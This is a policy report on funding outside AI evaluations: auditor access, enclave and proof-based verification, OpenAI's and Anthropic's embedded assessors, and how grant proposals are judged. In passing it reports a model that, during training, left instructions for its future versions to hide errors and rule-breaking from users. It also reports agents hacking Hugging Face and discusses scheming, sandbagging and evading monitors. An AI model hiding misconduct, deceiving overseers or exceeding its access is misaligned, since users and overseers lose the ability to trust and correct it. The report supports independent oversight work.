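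If the public model refuses to discuss a virus, a tester learns little about what information it could provide, even from many samples. OpenAI therefore gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, when it assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the specialists tried out their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

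Access to a model may not be enough for the most demanding tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them as an attacker might, to see how dangerous they could become in biology and hacking. It asked outsiders, including METR, to review the method and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the labs have the necessary machines and skills. The reviewers saw records of the tests over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its process in response. This was a sensible use of the reviewers' time, but it did not produce an independent measurement. Other researchers could attempt one after the models were out, too late to affect the decision to release them.

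Two papers on Open Philanthropy's reading list set out the general arguments about access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors who see only prompts and answers can find failures but have trouble explaining them or showing that none remain. With access to a model's internals, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt would push it towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also use training data and internal documents to decide where to look. Labs object that deeper access could leak their weights or methods, but the paper argues that labs can reduce this risk through technical controls, legal agreements and audits on their own premises.

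*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* identifies what access each kind of study needs. Much useful work needs more than a public API but far less than a copy of the weights. A lab could therefore keep the weights on its own servers and offer a research API with extra functions, such as token probabilities and fine-tuning. Asking for this is more practical than asking for the weights, though it doesn't help researchers study how training went wrong.

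UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. A tester who sees only the finished model could easily miss this behaviour, because later training may remove it or teach the model to conceal it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions), argues in a post collected in its *All Science Papers* that outsiders should routinely examine intermediate checkpoints, rewards and training data. Apollo intends to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument is still strong for hidden behaviour. It is much weaker for skills, which an evaluator can usually measure in the final model.

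Readers also need to know what access the evaluators had when they produced a published result. If two teams find no sign of deception, but one had an API for four days and the other had training records for four months, their findings deserve different weight. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on evaluation, proposes a standard way to report who the evaluators were, what they examined, their methods and resources, and who reviewed the work. A funder could require this of every grantee at almost no cost.

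### What Open Philanthropy wanted to know about access

Open Philanthropy made access one of the three strands of its 2025 call. It expected access to get harder, because labs would tighten security as their models became more valuable to thieves. It wanted ways to keep outside scrutiny meaningful despite the tighter security.

Open Philanthropy asked how little an auditor needs to know about a model's training to judge a lab's safety case, its argument that a system is safe. Suppose a lab argues that its model cannot help make a pathogen because the training data left out the relevant biology. Tests through an API can show that the model gives poor answers, but not whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. An auditor would at least need to see how the lab filtered the data and a sample of what got through. Open Philanthropy also asked for the strongest safety case that anyone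 could make and check at each level of access, which would show labs and auditors what they gain from more access.

Open Philanthropy asked what would stop outside testing at security levels SL-3 and SL-4. On this scale for protecting model weights, SL-3 should withstand organised criminals and SL-4 should withstand most operations by capable states. A lab at these levels may have to ban outside laptops or keep the model off the internet, and an agent that browses the web is hard to test offline. Open Philanthropy wanted protocols that evaluators could follow within these limits. It also asked how anyone should test models that labs use only internally, since ordinary customers never get an API for them.

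The call also covered the division of rights and duties between labs and evaluators, oversight of the evaluators themselves, and protection from legal liability.

### Legal protection for testers

Even researchers who need only public access can break labs' terms of service, which forbid some of what safety testing involves. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers said in a signed letter that labs applied these rules too broadly and that auditors feared account bans or legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. The signers also wanted direct channels for reporting flaws, so that researchers would not have to embarrass a company in public to get its attention.

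*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the proposal behind the letter, asks labs to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher trying 500 jailbreaks looks much like a criminal doing the same. A lab could vet researchers in advance, but it might then favour friendly ones. A university or a funder could vouch for them instead, which would be a useful and inexpensive role for a foundation.

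A safe harbour protects people who already have access to a model but doesn't give anyone more access. By 2026 evaluators were asking for both protection and more access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a public letter from September that set minimum conditions for working inside labs. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, which called for conditions including broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

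### Proving a result without revealing the model

Open Philanthropy's most ambitious questions were about verifiable auditing, in which a lab proves what happened in a test without showing anyone the model's weights. If it worked, verifiable auditing would make stricter security a much smaller obstacle to outside checks, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would take significant breakthroughs.

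One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A test would go roughly as follows:

1. The lab and the evaluator agree on a program to run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The lab loads the program into the enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in, so both sides can confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program.
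3. The lab sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and releases only the agreed results, together with a fingerprint of the weights.

An evaluation can run on a chip that hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the lab. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip or the program could expose the weights or the questions. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has built a proof of concept for this kind of evaluation.

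A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true:

1. The lab publishes a "commitment" to its weights. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights, but the lab cannot later pass off different weights as matching it.
2. The evaluator sends the test questions.
3. The lab runs the model and returns the answers with a proof that weights matching the commitment produced them.
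4. The evaluator checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the weights, and scores the answers.

In this basic version the lab sees the questions, so the evaluator can use them only once. The larger problem is cost, because the lab has to turn every calculation in the model into a form it can prove. If this made each run 1,000 times more expensive, the 5,000 model runs in the earlier example budget would cost $100 million instead of $100,000.

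Checking a random sample would be much cheaper. The lab would hand over all its answers, and the evaluator would then choose 30 runs for the lab to prove, at a cost of $600,000. If the lab had secretly used a different model in 10% of the runs, the chance of catching it would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If it had cheated in only 1% of them, the chance would be about 26%. Sampling can therefore expose widespread cheating but would probably miss a few altered answers, which can matter in a test for rare, dangerous behaviour.

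Size is a problem for enclaves too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is far more than a single AI chip can hold, so the protected area would have to cover many chips and the connections between them. Open Philanthropy asked what hardware this would need. It asked the same about a third technique, homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted.

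Tests of AI agents are harder to verify because the results also depend on websites, files and other software, so a proof about the model covers only part of the test. A commitment also shows only that the lab tested some fixed set of weights. Someone still has to check that customers, or the lab's own staff, are using the same weights.

Secrecy can also make the evaluation worse. Kapoor and colleagues discarded a set of runs because test questions had leaked, and an evaluator who received only a verified score could not have spotted the leak. For now these techniques are better suited to confirming a simple, well-tested measurement than to exploring how a new model behaves.

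### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Labs have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

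The four assessments differ in purpose and length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and people | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | Not announced | Findings, after redactions |
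| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | Not announced | General lessons, as the work progresses |

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives rewards for good ones. Apollo will see results from these runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards, and can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire's arrangement is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

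The publication terms for Apollo are better than those in OpenAI's earlier contracts. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 treated anything an assessor learned from an unreleased model as confidential and required written approval before publication. Under the new terms, OpenAI can remove confidential evidence but cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

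OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors money, API credits or both, and never to make payment depend on results. Some assessors, including METR, decline payment. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the tools and compute they need for independent tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

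Critics mostly object that the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule may well deter worried employees from getting in touch.

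Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve team members in many cases and can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI concedes part of the criticism in a footnote to the announcement, which says that METR's assessment is less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. METR wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

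The harshest criticism came from three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the firings may make other employees more cautious with assessors.

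OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

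Apollo's access may be deep enough to answer its own questions, and its team has much more time than earlier investigators had. Apollo has six people working for four months, or about 500 person-days, while three people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face case, or at most 18 person-days. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Relying on the material a lab chooses to provide is also risky. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data.

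### Anthropic's version

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of the evaluator METR had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic has no power to block what METR concludes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can insist on a few narrow kinds of redaction, but METR may object to them publicly as long as it keeps the removed text secret.

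Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This differs sharply from OpenAI's approved lists. In return, the team keeps its work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Other evaluators get much less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly.

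In an earlier project, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

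Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is serious because the report was about the danger of rapid progress. But a lab could give the same reason for almost any finding about how its research works, and outsiders cannot judge whether it applies to text they have not seen.

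This study was separate from the embedded programme, but its outcome suggests that deep access doesn't remove the need for trust. The public now has to take METR's word for the result instead of Anthropic's.

### What a funder can do

A funder can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing projects that need only public access. These projects can start at once, anyone can repeat them while the model remains available, and the lab has no say in what the researchers publish. Most benchmarks of agents' skills need only public access. But such projects do not establish whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance, and they cannot cover models that a lab uses only internally.

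Grantees can study open-weight models in much more depth than closed ones, and without anyone's permission. Open-weight models suit projects that develop a method, such as a way to detect that a model has recognised a test. However, the method may not work on a closed model with different training and additional safeguards. Developers of open-weight models also often keep their training data and intermediate checkpoints private, so grantees may be unable to find out where a behaviour came from.

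When a project needs access to a particular closed model, a foundation can try to negotiate on its grantees' behalf. It could seek a single agreement with the lab that guarantees every grantee a minimum testing period, a named contact and the right to publish. A professor working alone would struggle to get these terms. The foundation could also hold back part of a grant until the lab signs, and agree with the grantee in advance on a version of the project that uses public models if the lab doesn't sign.

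When evaluators negotiate access with a lab, the lab still has influence over the results. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said that when editing they considered the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Even if a grant pays a researcher's salary for long enough that they can afford to write an unwelcome report, the lab may not invite them back.

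Labs have also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. A funder that wanted to compare two labs might then have to pay for two teams, which could not easily share their evidence.

Money helps more directly with the infrastructure that makes access possible. Evaluators who hold a lab's secrets need strong security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic alerts, advice from outside experts, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. A small university group could not easily maintain defences like METR's, so a funder might pay for a shared secure facility.

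Foundations can also fund standard contracts, legal advice for testers, and research on enclaves and proofs. This work could help many evaluators and remain useful after current models are obsolete. It removes some of a lab's reasons for refusing access, but the lab can still refuse.

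## How do funders choose between proposals?

Funders have to choose between evaluation proposals before anyone knows whether the tasks will work, whether a lab will cooperate or how soon new models will make the test too easy. In 2025 Open Philanthropy relied mainly on its own staff and assigned one investigator to each serious candidate. For the UK's Systemic Safety Grants, more than 150 outside reviewers and an expert panel assessed proposals before the AI Security Institute made the final choice.

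### One proposal, two processes

Suppose a university group wants to study whether AI agents' scores on a standard computer-use test predict how many mistakes they make in a hospital's records system. Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the group would first have submitted an expression of interest, a short form that the funder uses to decide who should write a full proposal. Open Philanthropy suggested that groups that already had a plan spend no more than an hour on the form. It aimed to reply within three weeks, but could take longer if staff needed advice from busy outside experts. Groups that passed this stage then wrote a full proposal, which Open Philanthropy expected to take two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks for a reply.

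If staff were still interested, they introduced the group to a grant investigator, with whom it could revise the proposal before settling the budget. For example, the investigator might ask whether the hospital had agreed to share its error records, and the group could add a second hospital in case the first withdrew. An outside reviewer who saw only the written proposal would probably have marked it down for the missing agreement. But this process depends heavily on what one investigator knows and likes.

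Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment for the Systemic Safety Grants. Outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, according to the AI Security Institute. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity firm NCC Group, then judged the 82 on merit and potential impact, and the institute picked 20. The hospital study would have had to satisfy the reviewers, the panel and the institute, and none of them was there to help improve it.

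The institute's later schemes were closer to Open Philanthropy's. Both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project began with an expression of interest. The institute then gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who helped improve the full application, typically for two weeks in the Challenge Fund and four in the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project's final panel was independent of the sponsors, so nobody scored a proposal they had helped write.

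The UK AI Security Institute also changed the Challenge Fund while it was still open, after potential applicants complained that parts of it were slow or unclear. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced clearer guidance on costs and a switch to monthly payments, so grantees would no longer have to wait until their project ended to be paid.

Short first applications save researchers a lot of time. Suppose 300 groups compete for 20 grants. If each group writes a 40-hour application, they spend 12,000 hours, or 600 per grant. If each group instead spends one hour on a first form and the best 60 spend six more hours on a full proposal, the total is 660 hours, or 33 per grant.

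The first form applicants submit can be very short. It was 300 words for Open Philanthropy's call on technical safety research (Mendel, Nadeau and Favaloro, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*). Applicants can state a question and a method in that space but can hardly defend them, so reviewers may rely on the applicants' reputations.

### Success rates

The few programmes that have published figures funded fewer than one applicant in 13. The percentages below are upper limits, because the funders say only that they received "more than" a round number of applications.

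| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 300+ | 82 | 20 | 6.7% |
| Alignment Project, first round | 800+ | 101 | 60 | 7.5% |
| OpenAI's policy grants | 400+ | Not published | 14 | 3.5% |

The two UK programmes had similar overall success rates, but the Alignment Project rejected a larger share of applicants before the shortlist. It then funded 59% of shortlisted projects, compared with 24% in the Systemic Safety Grants. Applicants who reached the Alignment Project's long form therefore had good reason to spend a month on it.

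The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute says it assessed every one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Its published timetable allowed one week for this first review, from 10 to 17 September 2025. At half an hour each, 800 applications would take ten people a full working week. If the institute kept to the timetable, it rejected about seven in eight applicants after a fairly brief review. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries.

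A low success rate doesn't show that a funder turned away many good projects, since an easy initial application form also attracts weak ones. Success rates for Open Philanthropy's 2025 evaluation call and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call don't appear to be public. The Challenge Fund received more than a hundred applications in its first three months, but its success rate is also unknown.

### What counts in a proposal's favour

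Schmidt Sciences publishes the clearest list of what it looks for. The table applies its six criteria to the hospital study.

| Criterion | What it covers | A possible problem with the hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the research agenda | Whether the project serves the agenda's scientific aims | It measures only one hospital's software |
| Scientific quality and rigour | Sound methods and findings that generalise | Staff correct some errors before anyone records them |
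| Potential impact | Whether success would advance the field and reduce risk | No other hospital could use the result |
| Feasibility and scope | Whether the plan suits the budget and duration | The hospital takes a year to approve the study |
| Team expertise | Skills, capacity and time commitment | Nobody on the team knows hospital records |
| Cost effectiveness | Whether the budget is reasonable for the planned work | Most of the money goes on model runs the study doesn't need |

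Staff and outside reviewers consider these criteria together, with no published weights. Grants above $1 million must meet a higher standard, and Schmidt Sciences gives priority to those that are a main focus for the lead researcher. A professor who plans to spend one afternoon a week on a $3 million project is therefore at a disadvantage. Schmidt Sciences also prefers collaborations between several research groups.

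It lists four common reasons why proposals fail. Some have no core focus, and others describe their methods vaguely ("we will explore…") instead of naming experiments and comparisons. Some don't say what would happen if the project succeeded and what anyone would learn if it failed. The fourth reason, which matters most for evaluation, is proposing a tool or benchmark without a credible argument that it is valid.

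A group might propose 500 questions on hospital administration because the questions are hard and no existing test covers them. That explains why the benchmark would be new, but gives funders no reason to believe its scores. The proposal would be better if the group planned to take the questions from a log of real tasks, so that the test covers the work it claims to cover (construct validity). The group would also compare models' scores with their errors in a pilot, to check whether the scores predict the errors (predictive validity). To check resistance to training on the test, it would train a model on the published questions and see whether the score can rise while the error rate in the pilot stays the same.

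Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 criteria for benchmarks, a proposal had to meet all five requirements. Other features, such as a baseline that compared novices with professionals, only earned extra credit. Fixed requirements make rejections easier to predict, but they can exclude an excellent project that fails only one of them.

Under the Alignment Project's innovation criterion, proposals should "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", but much useful evaluation consists of running an old test on new models or checking someone else's result. A group that wanted to repeat the hospital study every six months would probably score well on feasibility and badly on innovation.

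Labs may have influenced which outside research received money from the Alignment Project, because its funders could use their own criteria. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic is another backer. The institute has not published the funders' scores.

The AI Security Institute asked Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This tests counterfactual value, which is what a grant adds beyond what would have happened anyway. None of Schmidt Sciences' six criteria covers this directly, though reviewers could consider it under potential impact.

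### A worked ranking

A simple formula shows how counterfactual value and access can change a funder's choice. It is only an illustration, and no funder is known to use it:

score = value × chance the labs would not do it × chance of success × chance of access ÷ cost in $ millions

Value is in arbitrary points.

| Project | Value | Labs would not do it | Success | Access | Cost ($m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
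| Cyber benchmark | 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Validity study | 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Study needing lab access | 12 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| The same study with access guaranteed | 12 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 8.4 |

Of the original three proposals, the validity study ranks first because it is cheap and labs are unlikely to do it, even though it has the lowest value. The study that needs lab access would be the most valuable, but it has only a 30% chance of getting that access. It would rank first if that chance were above 83%, so a vague promise from a lab would not be enough. If a funder could secure access by paying for lawyers and negotiators, it could spend up to $160,000 on them before the validity study became better value for money again.

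Most of these inputs are guesses. The costs are the most reliable, because an applicant can draw up a budget and get quotes. An access figure of 1 is also reasonable for a project that uses only public models. The 0.3 is a guess about how a lab will behave, and the estimates of the chances that a project will succeed and that labs will do the work themselves are barely more reliable. The value points are the least certain, because there is no common unit for comparing a hacking benchmark with a study of validity. If the funder had underestimated the benchmark's value by half and overestimated the study's by a factor of two, the correct scores would be 4.8 for the benchmark and 3.5 for the study, which would reverse their order.

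The formula also gives no value to a project that a lab would have done anyway. That is too low, because readers have more reason to trust an independent result. If an independent project keeps half its value when a lab does the same work, the cyber benchmark's score rises from 2.4 to 5.2 and the validity study's from 7.0 to 7.9. The order stays the same, but the benchmark looks like a much better use of money.

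A formula like this can be of some use to funders even if they don't trust the totals. If two staff members score the same proposal at 2 and 8, they can find out whether they disagree about access, cost or value. A call to the lab can settle a disagreement about access, but one about value will probably remain.

### How well can anyone judge a proposal?

Research on grant review suggests that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals reliably. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study did not test whether reviewers can recognise bad ones.

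Adding reviewers makes average scores more reliable if the reviewers' errors are independent. If any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2, the average scores of two separate groups of three would have a correlation of about 0.43, and those of two groups of ten about 0.71. This is the best argument for using a large pool of reviewers, as the UK does, rather than a single investigator. But averaging favours proposals that nobody dislikes, while a single investigator can back an odd idea that most reviewers would mark down.

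*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides the most relevant evidence for AI safety. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 safety research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had held a separate discussion.

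The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Chance alone would produce 50%. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Funders may therefore learn more by asking reviewers how confident they are than by just having them discuss the proposals.

To build a benchmark for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs they could check more directly, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at a low one. Almost all the other models scored close to chance, given a margin of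 error of about 10 points.

The 77% figure probably overstates how often reviewers would agree in practice, because the benchmark excludes close comparisons. A funder choosing the last of 20 winners is usually comparing proposals of similar quality, where agreement may be nearer to 53%. Nobody carried out the projects, so even when the researchers agreed, they could have preferred ones that would have failed.

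A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. This is a fair criticism of *TASTE* as a measure of experts' best judgement, but it matters less for the first stage of a large open call, where reviewers may not have much more time.

In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Talking to the applicant could clear up many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. More careful reading won't settle those, so a funder has to decide whose judgement to trust.

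These results are a reason not to let a model choose the winners. Changing the order of two proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs from different prompts. A model screening applications might similarly favour those that repeat the wording of the funder's call.

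Models could still help to remove clearly unsound proposals, but the early evidence isn't encouraging. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot unsound ideas among 1,099 machine-learning proposals. On a subset labelled by experts, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. If a funder received 700 unsound and 100 sound applications, screening with this prompt would save staff from reviewing about 390 unsound ones but would also reject 26 sound ones. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better at this narrower task.

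### Open calls and other ways to choose

Open calls are the best way to find people the funder has never heard of. The Alignment Project looked for economists and mathematicians, and its staff could hardly have listed suitable people at 466 institutions. Researchers also learn from these calls what a funder wants, even if they never apply. But open calls take a lot of staff time, and a funder can only choose among the ideas people submit.

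Invited grants work better when the funder already knows what is missing. If three groups have built hacking benchmarks and nobody has checked whether the scores predict real attacks, staff can ask a suitable team to check. But staff may invite people they already know, and others have no open call to apply to. Coefficient Giving, which has moved towards invited grants, says it will probably open more calls on AI governance but hasn't decided when.

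Bounties let a funder judge finished work, which is much easier than judging a plan. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited groups to plan bounties for beating the evaluation scores that companies report. Suppose a lab reports that its model passes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outsider gets the same model to pass 45%. The funder can check the claim by running the outsider's method and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. Such a bounty would also reveal when a lab had underestimated its model.

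Another bounty, *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, asked entrants for 2 to 20 examples of each task, including the material a model would see and the ideal answer. The organisers preferred tasks such as generating good new research ideas over tasks such as summarising papers. But ideal answers are easier to write for summaries than for research ideas, and an entrant who had 20 excellent ideas might do better to pursue them than to submit them.

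With general support, the funder chooses an organisation and lets it choose the projects. This suits evaluators who may have only a few days with an unreleased model and can't apply for a grant each time. The funder can look at years of past work, which is probably better evidence than a proposal. New groups have no such record, so they need another route to funding. For example, Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical safety research was open to requests ranging from quick grants for API credits to the first funding for a new organisation.

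### Speed and depth

The Challenge Fund's published stages take eight to ten weeks in total, and the Alignment Project planned to take about as long from its deadline to its decisions. Schmidt Sciences closed its 2026 call on 17 May and promised decisions in the summer. Open Philanthropy allowed about six weeks for its two written stages, not counting its investigation.

Delays this long matter for tests of what agents can do. At the 10-fold yearly growth in task length that METR found, a benchmark designed around eight-hour tasks would need tasks of about 12 hours by the end of a ten-week review. After six months it would need 25-hour tasks, and the original budget for human baselines would be far too small.

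The longer a project's results will stay useful, the more reason a funder has to review the proposal slowly. Suppose six more months of review would raise a project's chance of success from 70% to 80%, increasing its expected value by about 14%. If new models will make a benchmark useless in 18 months, the delay shortens its useful life by a third, and the funder should decide quickly. A method for checking validity might stay useful for ten years, so the same delay would shorten its useful life by only 5%. Funders could therefore decide on benchmarks within weeks and spend longer on research into methods, even if both are submitted to the same call.

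## How do funded questions differ from what labs study?

Labs evaluate models mainly to make decisions about their own products, while funders usually pay outsiders for knowledge that other people can use. The two agendas differ most on questions about social effects and about whether the tests themselves are any good. They overlap most on dangerous abilities, where outsiders often test for the same things as the labs, sometimes with the labs' money.

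### What labs need from a test

Before a release, a lab has to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell and what safeguards it needs. Its safety framework, a published policy for monitoring and responding to dangers, also commits it to certain tests. Product teams want to know whether customers will find the new version more useful than the old one. During training, engineers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, or as rewards the model learns from.

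For most of these purposes, a lab needs quick answers about its own model. If an engineer has to choose between two versions by Friday, a test that ranks them correctly is good enough, even if nobody knows what the scores mean for a hospital or a school.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers about why they test for social effects. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said companies focus on toxic language because they already manage it as a risk to their reputation, and that they worry less about bias. Ten interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the views are consistent with what labs publish.

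Funders can pay for questions whose answers don't help any one company. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Kind of question | What a lab asks | What a funder can ask outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the new version beat the old one on our test? | Does the test predict mistakes in real hospitals? |
| Comparison | How does our model look beside its rivals at launch? | How do all labs' models score under the same conditions? |
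| Replication | Can we reproduce the result internally? | Does an unconnected team get the same result? |
| Social effects | Could this output embarrass us or break the law? | Who is harmed, and how often? |
| Negative results | Should we drop this method? | What can others learn from its failure? |

Funders don't reliably pay for everything in the right-hand column. Open Philanthropy excluded fairness tests in 2023. The Alignment Project asked for more than incremental improvements, which puts replications at a disadvantage.

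### What published research shows

Published evaluations by developers and outsiders differ most on social effects. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores ranged from 0 for no coverage to 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. A second person independently scored 390 items as a check. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

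Developers scored lower than outsiders on all seven topics in a statistical model that accounted for differences between providers, countries and years. Outsiders' odds of a higher score were about 9 times those of developers on the topic with the smallest gap, and about 100 times on the topic with the largest.

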